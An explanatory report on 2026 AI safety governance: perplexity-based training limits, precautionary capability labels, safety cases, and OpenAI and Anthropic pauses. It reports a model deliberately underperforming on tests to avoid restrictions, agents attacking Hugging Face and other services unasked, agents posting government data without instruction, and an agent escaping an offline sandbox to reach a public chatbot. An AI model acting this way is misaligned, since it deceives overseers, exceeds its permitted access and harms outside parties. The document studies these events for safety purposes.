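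Thezvi thinks the unreleased models rule out the possibility that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace, though someone who looks only at released models could still argue for it. The difference matters for safety work because a single jump leaves researchers with one larger gap to close, but if the pace has doubled, the gap will keep widening unless their work speeds up too.

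METR saw no significant bottleneck that would stop further progress in the next 12 months, but its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the study, and it was not confident in this conclusion. McCandlish, the co-founder who replied for Anthropic, agreed that AI is speeding up the company's research but wrote that it is hard to say exactly how much. ETV Bharat quotes his promise that Anthropic would publish its own analysis.

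### Pachocki's case for log-perplexity

The best evidence about Anthropic's pace comes from data the public can't see. On 22 November 2026, Pachocki published a series of OpenAI's internal measurements in an essay, *Perplexity and Intelligence*, and asked other developers to adopt the same measure.

Log-perplexity is the average of −ln *p* over a text, where *p* is the probability the model gave each correct token. Perplexity is e raised to this average, roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model was in effect choosing between. For the text, OpenAI uses a fixed sample of its internal code that it keeps out of training, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*.

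| Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Abilities OpenAI saw or expects |
|---|---:|---|
| About 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 2.7 | Fluent conversation |
| About 0.91 (GPT-4) | 2.5 | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| About 0.76 (a later model) | 2.1 | Groundbreaking results on open problems in mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 (expected) | 2.0 | Further transformative abilities, of an unknown kind |

These seemingly small differences add up over a text. For a passage of 100 tokens, a model at 0.76 gives the correct continuation a probability about ten billion times as high as a model at 0.99 does.

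Pachocki argues that new and surprising abilities come mainly from better compression. A model that predicts data well could store it in less space, and to predict code well it must learn a lot about what programs do and what programmers want. Prompts and later training then bring out what the model has learned. He thinks benchmarks are a poor guide to this process because they become less useful over time, and he sees little point in using today's benchmarks to compare old models with new ones.

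His measure also works whether people or AI systems did the research, which is an advantage over counting computing power. A limit on training compute alone could have missed much of the acceleration METR found at Anthropic, because faster growth in compute did not cause it. A METR employee who posts as Tenobrus makes a similar point in a personal capacity, in a comment that thezvi quotes.

Pachocki's sense of urgency comes partly from OpenAI's experience with mathematics. The company had been giving its models open math problems for more than a year, and when it switched to the model at about 0.76, that model began solving them one after another. He thinks deep learning research could change just as suddenly, with many advances in pretraining in quick succession as soon as 2027. OpenAI's scores already improved much faster in 2026, which the company attributes mainly to long-term investment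 in research and computing power, and only partly to automation.

He therefore proposes that developers set common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and commit not to cross them until they reach a concrete milestone in their ability to understand and monitor AI. His example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which read the reasoning a model writes out and flag signs of misbehaviour. Developers would then agree on the next limit. He also wants them to agree on how to evaluate models in the 0.68 to 0.70 range, and how to challenge the safety cases for them, before they first use such models.

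The proposal leaves out most of what an agreement would need. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that Pachocki set no first limit and no date. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) adds that the proposal does not specify exactly what the milestone is, how anyone would measure it, or who would verify it. These omissions are forgivable in an opening proposal, but choosing the milestone will probably be harder than choosing the number.

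Pachocki lists four weaknesses of the measure himself, which Mint's *What is perplexity metric* sets out:

- Developers train and test on different data, so their scores are hard to compare.
- The score does not correspond directly to any task people care about.
- It misses advances outside pretraining, above all step-by-step reasoning, which makes models much more capable without lowering their perplexity.
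- Nobody knows the lowest possible score. As models approach it, smaller improvements will correspond to larger leaps in intelligence.

The third weakness is the most serious for anyone who wants to use the score as a limit. A limit set a little below GPT-4's score in 2023 would have allowed nearly all of OpenAI's progress up to GPT-5.2.

The unknown floor makes it hard to know how far apart successive limits should be. If the lowest possible score on OpenAI's code is 0.60, a drop from 0.76 to 0.70 removes more than a third of the remaining error. If the lowest possible score is 0.30, the same drop removes about an eighth.

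*Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows that lower perplexity does not guarantee more correct answers, because a more confident model can have lower perplexity than a more accurate one. In an invented example, one model ranks the correct token first 90% of the time, giving it a probability of 0.6 in those cases and 0.3 in the rest. Another model ranks the correct token first only 80% of the time, giving it 0.9 in those cases and 0.1 in the rest. The second model is less accurate but has the lower log-perplexity, 0.54 against 0.58.

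Thezvi questions whether the lower score caused the breakthrough in mathematics. Many things about OpenAI's models were improving at the same time, so the lower score and the new ability could have appeared together without one causing the other. Even a perfect past correlation would not let a developer predict which ability comes next.

Differences in how companies split text into tokens also make their models' losses harder to compare. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI does, which lowers its average loss per token. Suppose two companies' models predict a text equally well, each with a total loss of 1,000. If one company divides the text into 1,250 tokens and the other into 1,500, their models score 0.80 and 0.67 per token, and the second appears to have passed the range that worries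 Pachocki.

Dividing the total by the number of bytes in the text would remove this difference. Several OpenAI employees replied that the adjustment is easy and that they were not making a specific proposal. Davidmanheim agrees that the adjustment is possible but thinks a good-faith proposal should not leave competitors to explain why they need it.

Developers would also need to test their models on the same text. Microsoft reported a log-perplexity of 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model, close to that of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. The two figures could be compared directly because Microsoft uses OpenAI's tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, and OpenAI let it use the same test data. Other companies could make such comparisons too, but a model trained on code similar to the test text would have an advantage, and the test would lose its value if the text leaked into training data.

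Toby Ord, who co-wrote *Probing the Improbable*, worries that the shape of OpenAI's curve comes from how the company measured it. Thezvi doubts this but considers it possible, and notes that OpenAI admits to having little held-out data. He also mentions a concern that the company may not have corrected for the tokenizer it introduced with GPT-4o. If that tokenizer splits code into fewer tokens, it would raise the average loss per token and could hide real progress after GPT-4. The curve would then look too flat before 2026, and the recent steepening would look like a bigger departure from the earlier trend than it was.

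Developers could also game a limit. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, thinks a company could easily worsen its model's perplexity while barely harming the abilities it cares about. Davidmanheim agrees that deliberately sabotaging the score would be simple, but replies that most other plausible measures would be easier to game. An outside evaluator with access to the training run might notice this, but would not from the published score alone.

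Anthropic has not yet published comparable scores. Thezvi reports that Anthropic has said it prefers capability evaluations. Thezvi also reports that securities rules may restrict what the company can disclose until 14 December, after its stock-market listing.

Stein-Perlman objects more broadly that a limit on trained models would not stop research. A company that stopped at 0.70 could use the wait to find better training methods, and its first model after the limit was lifted might go far beyond 0.68. He would rather cap computing power or delay deployment.

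## Acting when a dangerous capability cannot be ruled out

When tests leave a developer unsure whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, the usual rule is now to treat the model as if it had. The developer applies the safeguards meant for the higher level and keeps testing. In 2025, Anthropic required these stricter safeguards for any model it had not yet found to be sufficiently far below the threshold. OpenAI follows nearly the same rule when it "cannot rule out" a capability.

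A precautionary classification of this kind is a decision about safeguards, but readers can easily mistake it for a finding that the model has the dangerous ability. When OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, it wrote that it had no definitive evidence that the model could fully automate cyberattacks. But Fortune (2026) quotes Sam Altman as calling it OpenAI's first model that "hits 'high'" for cybersecurity. Fortune (2025) had earlier interpreted a precautionary label on another OpenAI product to mean that the product could help novices create biological threats, which OpenAI had not established. Readers who make this mistake will think the danger has already arrived, and may feel misled if the developer later removes the label.

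### When the precaution is worth its cost

The calculation for deciding when extra testing is worthwhile also applies to safeguards. Let *q* be the probability that a model has a dangerous ability, which would cause an expected harm of 100 if nobody acted. A safeguard that prevents all of this harm but imposes a burden of 1, in the same units, is worth adopting once *q* exceeds 1%. The table shows how this threshold changes for other measures.

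| Measure | Cost | Share of harm prevented | Better than doing nothing if *q* exceeds |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Cheap, effective filters | 1 | 100% | 1% |
| Cheap, partly effective filters | 1 | 50% | 2% |
| Costly, effective filters | 10 | 100% | 10% |
| Costly, partly effective filters | 10 | 50% | 20% |
| Full halt | 40 | 100% | 40% |

The last row overstates the case for a halt, because the developer could use filters instead. Compared with the partly effective filters, a halt costs an additional 39 and prevents at most an additional 50, so it is better only if *q* exceeds 78%. If *q* is 50%, a halt is better than doing nothing but worse than the filters.

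"Cannot rule out" could describe a probability of 3% or 60%. Inexpensive filters are worthwhile in either case. But a developer considering a halt should say roughly how likely it thinks the capability is, because the decision depends on it.

### How developers have applied the rule

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3, its safeguards for models that could significantly help people with basic training make chemical or biological weapons. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (Anthropic, 2025) reports that Opus 4 clearly outperformed Claude Sonnet 3.7 on some related tasks, and that some outside testers found it qualitatively different from any model they had tried. Anthropic still didn't know whether this amounted to significant help. It noted that the closer a model is to a threshold, the longer it takes to determine whether the model has crossed it.

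As a precaution, Anthropic added filters, at first only for biological weapons, and offered rewards to outsiders who found ways around them. It also added more than 100 security controls, including a limit on how fast data could leave the computers that held the weights. Because the weights are very large files, the limit would make copying them take longer and give Anthropic more time to notice a theft. The company wanted practice with these safeguards before a model clearly needed them, and said it might remove them if Opus 4 turned out to be below the threshold.

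Two months later OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and run programs, as "High" in biology and chemistry. The company admitted in its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) that it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. Test results were mixed. The model correctly answered four of ten hard questions that required a thorough literature search, while o3 averaged 1.5, but it did no better than earlier models at troubleshooting virology experiments. Seven outside experts thought it would be most useful to people who already had laboratory experience. A beginner would still need practical skills, and the model made mistakes that could set back even a semi-experienced person by months.

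OpenAI applied the label because earlier models had already been close to the threshold and because several small improvements can add up to a large one. This is a good argument, since five successive gains of 15% about double an ability, though none looks alarming. A developer that compares each model only with the previous one could cross a threshold without noticing.

In the same tests, experts found that the model gave no significant help with designing new biological threats beyond what existing resources offered. Anthropic's current policy sets separate thresholds for known chemical and biological weapons (CB-1) and new ones (CB-2). A developer that can't rule out that its model has reached CB-1, but has good evidence that it hasn't reached CB-2, can apply only the CB-1 safeguards. Anthropic had reasoned similarly about Opus 4, for which it ruled out the need for the still stricter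 ASL-4 safeguards.

With GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI extended the rule to cybersecurity. A model rates "High" in this field if it removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three of the company's tests: competing in hacking contests, exploiting flaws in web applications, and attacking simulated networks. It completed 12 of the 15 network scenarios, compared with eight for GPT-5.2-Codex. OpenAI regards passing all three tests as "necessary but not sufficient" for a High rating, partly because the simulated networks lacked defenders who might have detected and stopped the attack.

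Tests of this kind are better at ruling out a dangerous ability than at confirming one. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of having the ability, that every model with the ability passes, and that 30% of those without it pass too. A model that fails lacks the ability, but one that passes has only a 27% chance of having it. OpenAI's scoring also makes passing easier, because a model needs to succeed in only one of 16 attempts to pass a network scenario. A model that succeeds in 5% of attempts would pass 56% of the time. This scoring is sensible for a warning, but a pass is little evidence of how reliably the model could carry out an attack.

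There was also evidence against the label. The security company Irregular tested GPT-5.3-Codex on a separate set of multi-stage attacks, and the model solved none of them. OpenAI applied the safeguards anyway. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, the company sent suspicious requests to the less capable GPT-5.2 and expected this to affect very little traffic. People who often used the riskier functions had to verify their identity. Because the safeguards caused so little disruption, OpenAI was probably right to apply them before it had settled whether the label was correct.

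GPT-6 Astra is the only case here in which OpenAI first could not rule out a dangerous capability and later reached a finding. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out the "Critical" level of cyber capability. It had only preliminary test results and expert assessments from the previous few days. It paused some internal work on Astra and began monitoring everything the model did as an agent.

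By 1 September OpenAI had much better evidence. Astra had scored 100% on a test of developing attacks from known flaws, but those flaws might have appeared in its training data. OpenAI therefore built another test from 20 serious flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, all disclosed between June and August. During that test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led assessments, it also broke out of a well-protected browser's sandbox and, starting from an ordinary user's account, gained full control of a well-protected operating system.

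If OpenAI had waited for this evidence, Astra would have worked for another 25 days without some of the controls it turned out to need. This is the best argument so far for acting on doubt, but it is a single case. OpenAI resolved it quickly because a computer can check whether an attack on software works, and nobody can check help with a biological weapon in the same way.

### False alarms and misses

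Applying safeguards whenever a dangerous capability cannot be ruled out can be the right policy even if most of the models turn out not to have the capability. Suppose a developer applies safeguards to 20 models, only one of which has it. If the safeguards cost $1 million per model and prevent $100 million in harm, the developer spends $20 million to avoid $100 million in harm, even though 19 of the models did not need them. If they cost $10 million per model, the developer spends $200 million to prevent the same harm and would have done better to apply no safeguards.

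The drawbacks of a precaution therefore deserve as much attention as the danger, and some of them fall on users. OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards might slow or stop legitimate work, including long tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. In ChatGPT, a person could review the flagged action and continue, but a task running through another company's software would stop. The safeguards could also disrupt defensive security work, delaying some of the repairs that would make attacks harder.

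A filter can be very accurate and still produce mostly false alarms. If 10 of a million requests are dangerous, and the filter catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging 0.1% of the rest, it will stop nine dangerous requests and about 1,000 harmless ones. Blocking those harmless requests may be justified to prevent a mass-casualty attack, provided that the harmless users can appeal or get an exemption. Anthropic offered exemptions from some of its biological filters to organisations it had vetted.

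OpenAI applies a similar rule to alerts during its own research. Staff are expected to pause an activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false (Help Net Security, *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, 2026). If a training run had five such false alarms a week and each stopped it for two hours, it would lose about 6% of its time. Moving to more secure systems also caused significant costs and delays. OpenAI moved safety research first because some work meant to make models safer also needed those systems.

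If developers never revisit a label and every new model gets it, outsiders can no longer use it to tell which model increased the danger. NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praised OpenAI's ChatGPT agent decision in *Risky Business* as an example for other developers. But OpenAI used almost the same words for GPT-5, and it was still treating new models as "High" in biology in February 2026.

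Cheap safeguards also give a developer less reason to find out whether a model has the dangerous capability. If *q* is 10% and effective safeguards cost 1, a perfect test would save the developer 0.9 on average, because nine times out of ten it would show that the safeguards could be turned off. The developer would not pay more than that for a test, although regulators and other developers might learn a great deal from the result. This is a reason for governments or the industry as a whole to pay for expensive trials.

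When a developer assigns a model a safety level as a precaution, it can be unclear which commitments apply. In a comment on the EA Forum post *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, one reader asked whether Anthropic had technically avoided breaking an earlier commitment because it had only treated Opus 4 as an ASL-3 model. A developer could prevent such arguments by stating in advance which commitments apply when it cannot rule out a dangerous capability and which apply only once it has confirmed one.

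Misses are harder to count than false alarms. Apollo Research found that GPT-5.3-Codex sometimes deliberately did badly on questions about subjects such as biology and chemistry, in some cases reasoning explicitly about avoiding restrictions on its deployment. Suppose that, in the earlier example, a model with the dangerous ability fails the test on purpose 20% of the time. A model that fails then still has a 3% chance of having the ability, which is enough to justify effective filters that cost 1. Developers should probably make such cheap filters standard for all their strongest models, and consider whether they can rule out a capability only when deciding on more expensive measures.

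When OpenAI decides whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, it counts refusals in biology tests as correct answers, so that refusing can't make a model appear less capable than it is.

Safeguards can fail as well. In OpenAI's test of attempts to bypass cyberattack restrictions, Astra itself refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, someone who tried ten times would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. OpenAI also uses filters and watches for suspicious accounts, so the real chance should be lower, but a single refusal rate is not enough to judge whether a safeguard is effective.

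### A laboratory trial with novices

The best public evidence on whether the early biological alarms were false comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), a randomized trial of 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. One group could use the internet but no language models, while the other could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters turned off. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was a harmless one that biologists often use to carry genes into cells.

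The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with language models succeeded (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without them (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The models might therefore have cut the chance of success by three quarters or multiplied it by more than two and a half.

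The interval is wide because few people succeeded. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% and 40.4%. With the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a real doubling of the odds. To have the usual 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2%, a trial would need roughly 300 people in each group, four times as many as this one had.

Other results suggest that the models helped somewhat. Among people with models, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of people without them, and those with models succeeded about six days sooner. They also got further at 21 of the 22 tracked steps. Hong and colleagues combined the data from all the tasks after the trial and estimated that models make success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. But both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language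 model, and the models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials.

The trial is good evidence against assuming that a model which beats experts on written questions will turn beginners into competent virologists. It doesn't show that Anthropic's precaution with Opus 4 was a false alarm, although participants used models from the same series. The interval easily includes a doubling of a novice's chance of success, which many people would call significant help. The average effect could also hide a larger effect on the few most persistent people, who matter most for this risk.

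The trial is even weaker evidence about the models of late 2026. Hong and colleagues warn against using it as a worst-case estimate or applying it to models with better tools. Later models may make fewer mistakes with DNA sequences, and people are getting better at using models. But models can't do the physical work themselves, so progress on written tests may still overstate progress in the laboratory. The trial's tasks were also easier than a real attempt would be, because they left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, and split the work into separate exercises.

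Hong and colleagues published their results nine months after Anthropic released Opus 4 in May 2025. A developer that waited for such evidence before adding safeguards would have left the model without them all that time, and still would not have had a clear answer.

### Safety cases

A developer that decides to treat a model as dangerous still has to show that its safeguards are good enough. This is the purpose of a safety case, which *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines as a structured argument, based on evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Companies already write such arguments for aircraft and nuclear power stations. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) also ties the argument to a particular context. The same model might be safe enough on an isolated computer but too dangerous with internet access.

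A safety case puts the burden of proof on the developer, while precautionary classification lets a developer with inconclusive evidence go ahead with more safeguards. In 2024, Anthropic explored combining the two by sketching safety cases for an imaginary model. The model's developers could not rule out that it was capable of causing a catastrophe or of deliberately failing their tests, so they could not simply argue that it was too weak to do harm.

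On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should have to write structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The Chinese journalist 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, sets out the procedure:

1. The training team explains how it will discourage misbehaviour during training, keep the model contained, and monitor it.
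2. Someone from another team writes a dissent report that looks for holes in the argument and gives an independent estimate of the risk. The training team has to respond.
3. Senior leaders review the case, including the head of safety and the chief scientist. Any one of them can veto the run.
4. Once training is under way, it stops automatically if staff don't respond to a high-priority alert in time. A newly discovered flaw that could invalidate the case sets off a plan to pause every affected run.

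The dissent report is a good way to find the kind of flaw that can account for most of the total risk. Giving each reviewer a veto makes the company more likely to stop a safe run, but one company's leaders can reconsider the next day, so the mistake does less harm than it might if rival developers shared the veto. All the reviewers still work for OpenAI, but the proposal would give auditors enough access to verify the case. That access matters most when the reviewers are under pressure to approve the case.

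*Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* (thezvi) concludes that the proposal might not be enough, but would be far better than current practice if OpenAI carried it out in full. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star". It doubts that developers can yet make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because models become more complex in unforeseen ways at each new level of capability.

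It is especially hard to find evidence that a model will not want to cause harm. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) describes a training method in which AI systems argue with each other and people judge the answers. The developer would have to defend four claims:

- Training has come close to the best possible play for both sides.
- A system trained that well makes mistakes in at most a small share of cases.
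- The share of mistakes stays small after release, with the help of further training.
- Mistakes at that rate cannot lead to an unacceptable outcome.

Even the claims about mistakes are difficult to test. To show with 95% confidence that a model makes fewer than one serious mistake in a million tasks, a developer would need to run about three million representative tests without finding a serious mistake. If the model performed ten million tasks a day, it could still average nearly ten serious mistakes daily. The argument therefore fails where a few mistakes could cause a catastrophe.

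OpenAI has some encouraging evidence about Astra's behaviour. It took the hardest tasks from the evaluation behind the Hugging Face attack and added traps to test whether a model would attack the surrounding systems instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, attacked them in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. But a model that recognises a trap may avoid it without being any safer elsewhere, so this result can support a safety case only alongside other evidence.

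Containment is easier to argue for because a team can keep attacking the barriers and fix the weaknesses it finds. In November, OpenAI reported that it had introduced safety cases and that its new requirements slowed releases. It now keeps frontier training runs off the live internet and has its strongest models try to escape or contact agents they are supposed to be isolated from. It relies heavily on these barriers during training because it can't yet fully rely on the model's alignment.

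Barriers can also have gaps. In September, after OpenAI had strengthened its research systems, an agent bypassed the company's internet restrictions and questioned a public chatbot. A safety case that depended on those restrictions being secure would have been wrong. To make an honest case for a training run, a developer would have to state how much harm the model could do before monitors caught such an escape, and how quickly staff could stop it.

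Developers can probably gather that kind of evidence for a limited run on isolated computers, but they can't yet gather it for an agent that works for millions of people with access to their accounts. If OpenAI required the same rigour for both, it would have to stop releasing such agents. If it accepts weaker evidence, outsiders will need a way to tell whether the review is more than a formality. One useful sign would be the number of runs the reviewers have refused or changed, which OpenAI could publish without revealing anything about how it trains its models.

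## Pauses, delays and limits on the pace of development

A developer that can't make a good enough safety case for a training run has to stop, postpone or slow the work. These three start for different reasons and end in different ways, though people tend to call all of them a pause.

| Measure | What triggers it | What stops | What continues | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halt after an incident | A model escapes its controls or causes harm | Training and internal use that the same fault could affect | Repairs, safety tests and usually the sale of released models | Staff repair the fault and test the repair |
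| Planned delay | The developer expects its safeguards to be late | One step, such as the start of a training run | Other research, training and sales | The new date arrives and the safeguards are ready |
| Limit on the rate of progress | Each new model or gain in capability | Whatever would exceed the agreed rate | Slower development | Nothing, until someone changes the limit |
| Open-ended stop | A judgment that nobody can yet make more capable AI safe | All work towards more capable models | Use of existing models, and safety research | Evidence that somebody can |

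A halt after an incident has the clearest end because staff know which fault to repair, but it starts too late to prevent the first harm. A planned delay can start before anything goes wrong, though the developer has to decide for itself what counts as ready. A limit on the rate of progress depends less on tests because nobody has to prove that a particular model is dangerous, but it also slows harmless progress. An open-ended stop protects people most, but it also places the largest burden on them, and its end is the hardest to define.

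### From a six-month pause to pacing

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute's open letter asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. No leading developer did so. Two months later, OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) suggested limiting the rate of progress instead. The leading developers could agree, with the backing of a new international organisation, to cap how much frontier capability grows each year. OpenAI thought that tracking computing power and energy use could help enforce such rules. It did not specify the cap.

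In July 2026, more than 1,100 AI workers signed a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the American government to support an international effort to build the technical and political tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter, according to headlines collected by The AI Daily Brief (2026). Companies could endorse it more easily than the 2023 letter because the signatories wanted the means to slow down and did not ask anyone to stop on a particular date.

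In September, Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down now. The first was that AI had been improving much faster since roughly the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next models. The second was the attack on Hugging Face, in which a swarm of agents went after targets nobody had asked it to attack. He urged every frontier company to act as if that incident had happened to it.

Amodei uses "pacing" to mean that companies take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and that outside evaluators confirm they have done so. It does not mean halting training. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as controlling when AI systems above a given level of capability are developed in a country or worldwide. The difference matters if AI speeds up safety research as well as capabilities. If both improved twice as fast, a company could still meet Amodei's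 standard, but the dangerous capabilities would arrive in half the time. Legislatures and courts would not have sped up, which is a reason to consider when capabilities arrive as well as whether they are safeguarded. Amodei partly accepts this, since he also wants to give the public more time to deliberate.

### The halts of August and September

In July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face and, as Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports, four other services that the company did not name. As soon as OpenAI understood what had happened, it suspended the use of frontier models in its research clusters for any run that could execute code or reach the internet through tools. It then reviewed each kind of work separately and allowed some to resume under new controls.

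On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a further halt. For two weeks, the company had stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, while staff attacked and strengthened its research environments and extended its monitoring. It attributed the halt to the July incident and early signs that Astra might have critical cyber capabilities. The largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold after the two weeks, but smaller runs went on because OpenAI wanted evidence of how the model behaved before committing to the large one. According to its *Path to Astra*, it restarted the large run on 28 August.

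This was much less than a halt to development, since OpenAI announced no stop to pretraining and kept testing models throughout. But it restarted work in a sensible order. A small run can reveal a fault in the training method while the model is still weak enough to contain, and a developer that stopped the small runs too would have missed the chance to find that fault before the large one.

Anthropic's models also attacked outside organisations during tests that summer. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August, Anthropic disclosed that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. An environment is a set of tasks and supporting software in which a model practises. Pausing only the risky ones disrupts less work than stopping all training, but the developer has to know which ones are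 risky, and in July OpenAI had misjudged how well its own test environment was sealed.

OpenAI's second halt followed the escape of 20 September, when an agent on a supposedly offline search task reached a public chatbot. The safety case for the run had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet. OpenAI stopped the run and later decided to stop all other training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* quotes two conditions for resuming. OpenAI had to confirm that it had closed the gap and test the system further with simulated attacks. The company also abandoned the model involved rather than resume its training, even though the training process had correctly penalised the agent's actions.

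OpenAI announced the pause on 25 September, hours after disclosing that its agents had acted in unexpected ways over the summer while gathering information from federal government websites. In one case, they took freely available data from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere on the internet without being told to. OpenAI's own report points to the escape as the reason for the pause, but many readers probably concluded that it was the activity on government websites, because *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reported the two announcements together.

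The halt ended on 1 October. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company's figure of 11 days, which fits a count from 20 September, when OpenAI stopped the one affected run. If OpenAI decided on the wider halt the same day it announced it, most of the work stopped for six days.

During those days, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws that let them escape, move between systems and reach the internet, but they found no easy way to do so while hiding from the company's monitors. One of the flaws was in Brotli, a widely used program for compressing data, whose developers then released a corrected version. The exercise also shows why a developer can't simply switch everything off after an escape, since OpenAI needed capable agents to test whether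 its repairs would hold against such agents.

After July, OpenAI reduced its research systems' connections to the internet but kept some for logging and similar services, and the agents found weaknesses in almost all of them. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that frontier training now runs without internet access until OpenAI believes its safeguards are adequate. This restriction will probably do more for safety than the pause did, because it still applies now that training has resumed.

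OpenAI expects to have to stop again as AI develops, according to Condon. If halts become routine, the company will in effect be limiting its own pace, but accidents will determine the timing. A planned delay would let it make the same repairs before an agent found the gap.

### Anthropic's delay

Anthropic's delay was planned in this way. The company moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November 2026 to January 2027. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety by then. Research, sales and reinforcement learning on existing models could continue in the meantime.

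Amodei called the six-week delay a substantial concession in an industry where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. According to The Straits Times, the delay let Anthropic move staff to security and monitoring, where they found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. The number is hard to interpret because an out-of-date program on a laptop would count the same as a flaw that let a thief copy the weights, and Anthropic might have fixed many of the issues without the delay. Still, it is reasonable to fix security issues before creating new weights that a thief would want.

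OpenAI and Anthropic have both said that they lose something by slowing down. OpenAI wrote that its September halt came at "a real competitive cost", and complained that it makes such decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day Amodei published his essay, but that is weak evidence either way about whether slowing down hurts the company. As Tech Trenches points out, index funds had to buy the shares that day, and Anthropic had already told investors on 26 October that it had delayed a pretraining run by more than a month.

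### A waiting period for new models

A single delay postpones the next model but does not change how quickly later models follow one another. To limit that pace, Anthropic has adopted a waiting period. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that after training a model that "advances the frontier", the company will wait 14 days before using it in research meant to make future models more capable. Research on alignment, security and safety is exempt. Anthropic calls the waiting period an experiment and may lengthen it.

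Amodei wants the law to require a longer waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, which a qualified government agency could increase substantially. He sees recursive self-improvement as a spectrum. At one end, AI helps engineers with chores such as writing code to filter data, as it has for years. At the other, models build their successors with no human intervention or understanding. He thinks this may soon be possible and that no company should do it. The waiting period is meant to draw a line between these two ends.

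Suppose a company produces a new generation of models every 120 days, or about three a year. If a wait adds its full length to that time, a 14-day wait makes each generation take 134 days, so the company produces 120/134 as many a year, or about 10% fewer. A 60-day wait means 33% fewer, and a 90-day wait means 43% fewer.

These figures are upper limits, because staff keep doing research with the old model during the wait. If the new model would make research *s* times as fast as the old one, the company loses only *w* × (1 − 1/*s*) days of progress in a wait of *w* days.

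| Wait | If it adds fully | If the new model doubles research speed | If the new model adds 20% to research speed |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 14 days | 10% fewer generations a year | 6% | 2% |
| 60 days | 33% | 20% | 8% |
| 90 days | 43% | 27% | 11% |

The rule therefore has little effect when a new model barely helps with research, and a large effect when the model helps a lot, which is when recursive self-improvement is most dangerous. Few other rules adjust in this way without testing the model's capabilities.

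A wait also limits how many times a year a company can use one model to help build the next. Even if research and training took no time, a company that waited 14 days each time could complete at most 26 rounds a year. A 60-day wait would allow six, and a 90-day wait four. At today's pace, no company could come close to 26 rounds a year, so Anthropic's rule mainly protects against a sudden acceleration and serves as practice for a stricter rule.

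The six-week delay in pretraining is longer at first. A company that waits 14 days each generation loses at most six weeks over three generations, which take a little more than a year. After that, the waiting period has the larger effect, provided that the company keeps to it.

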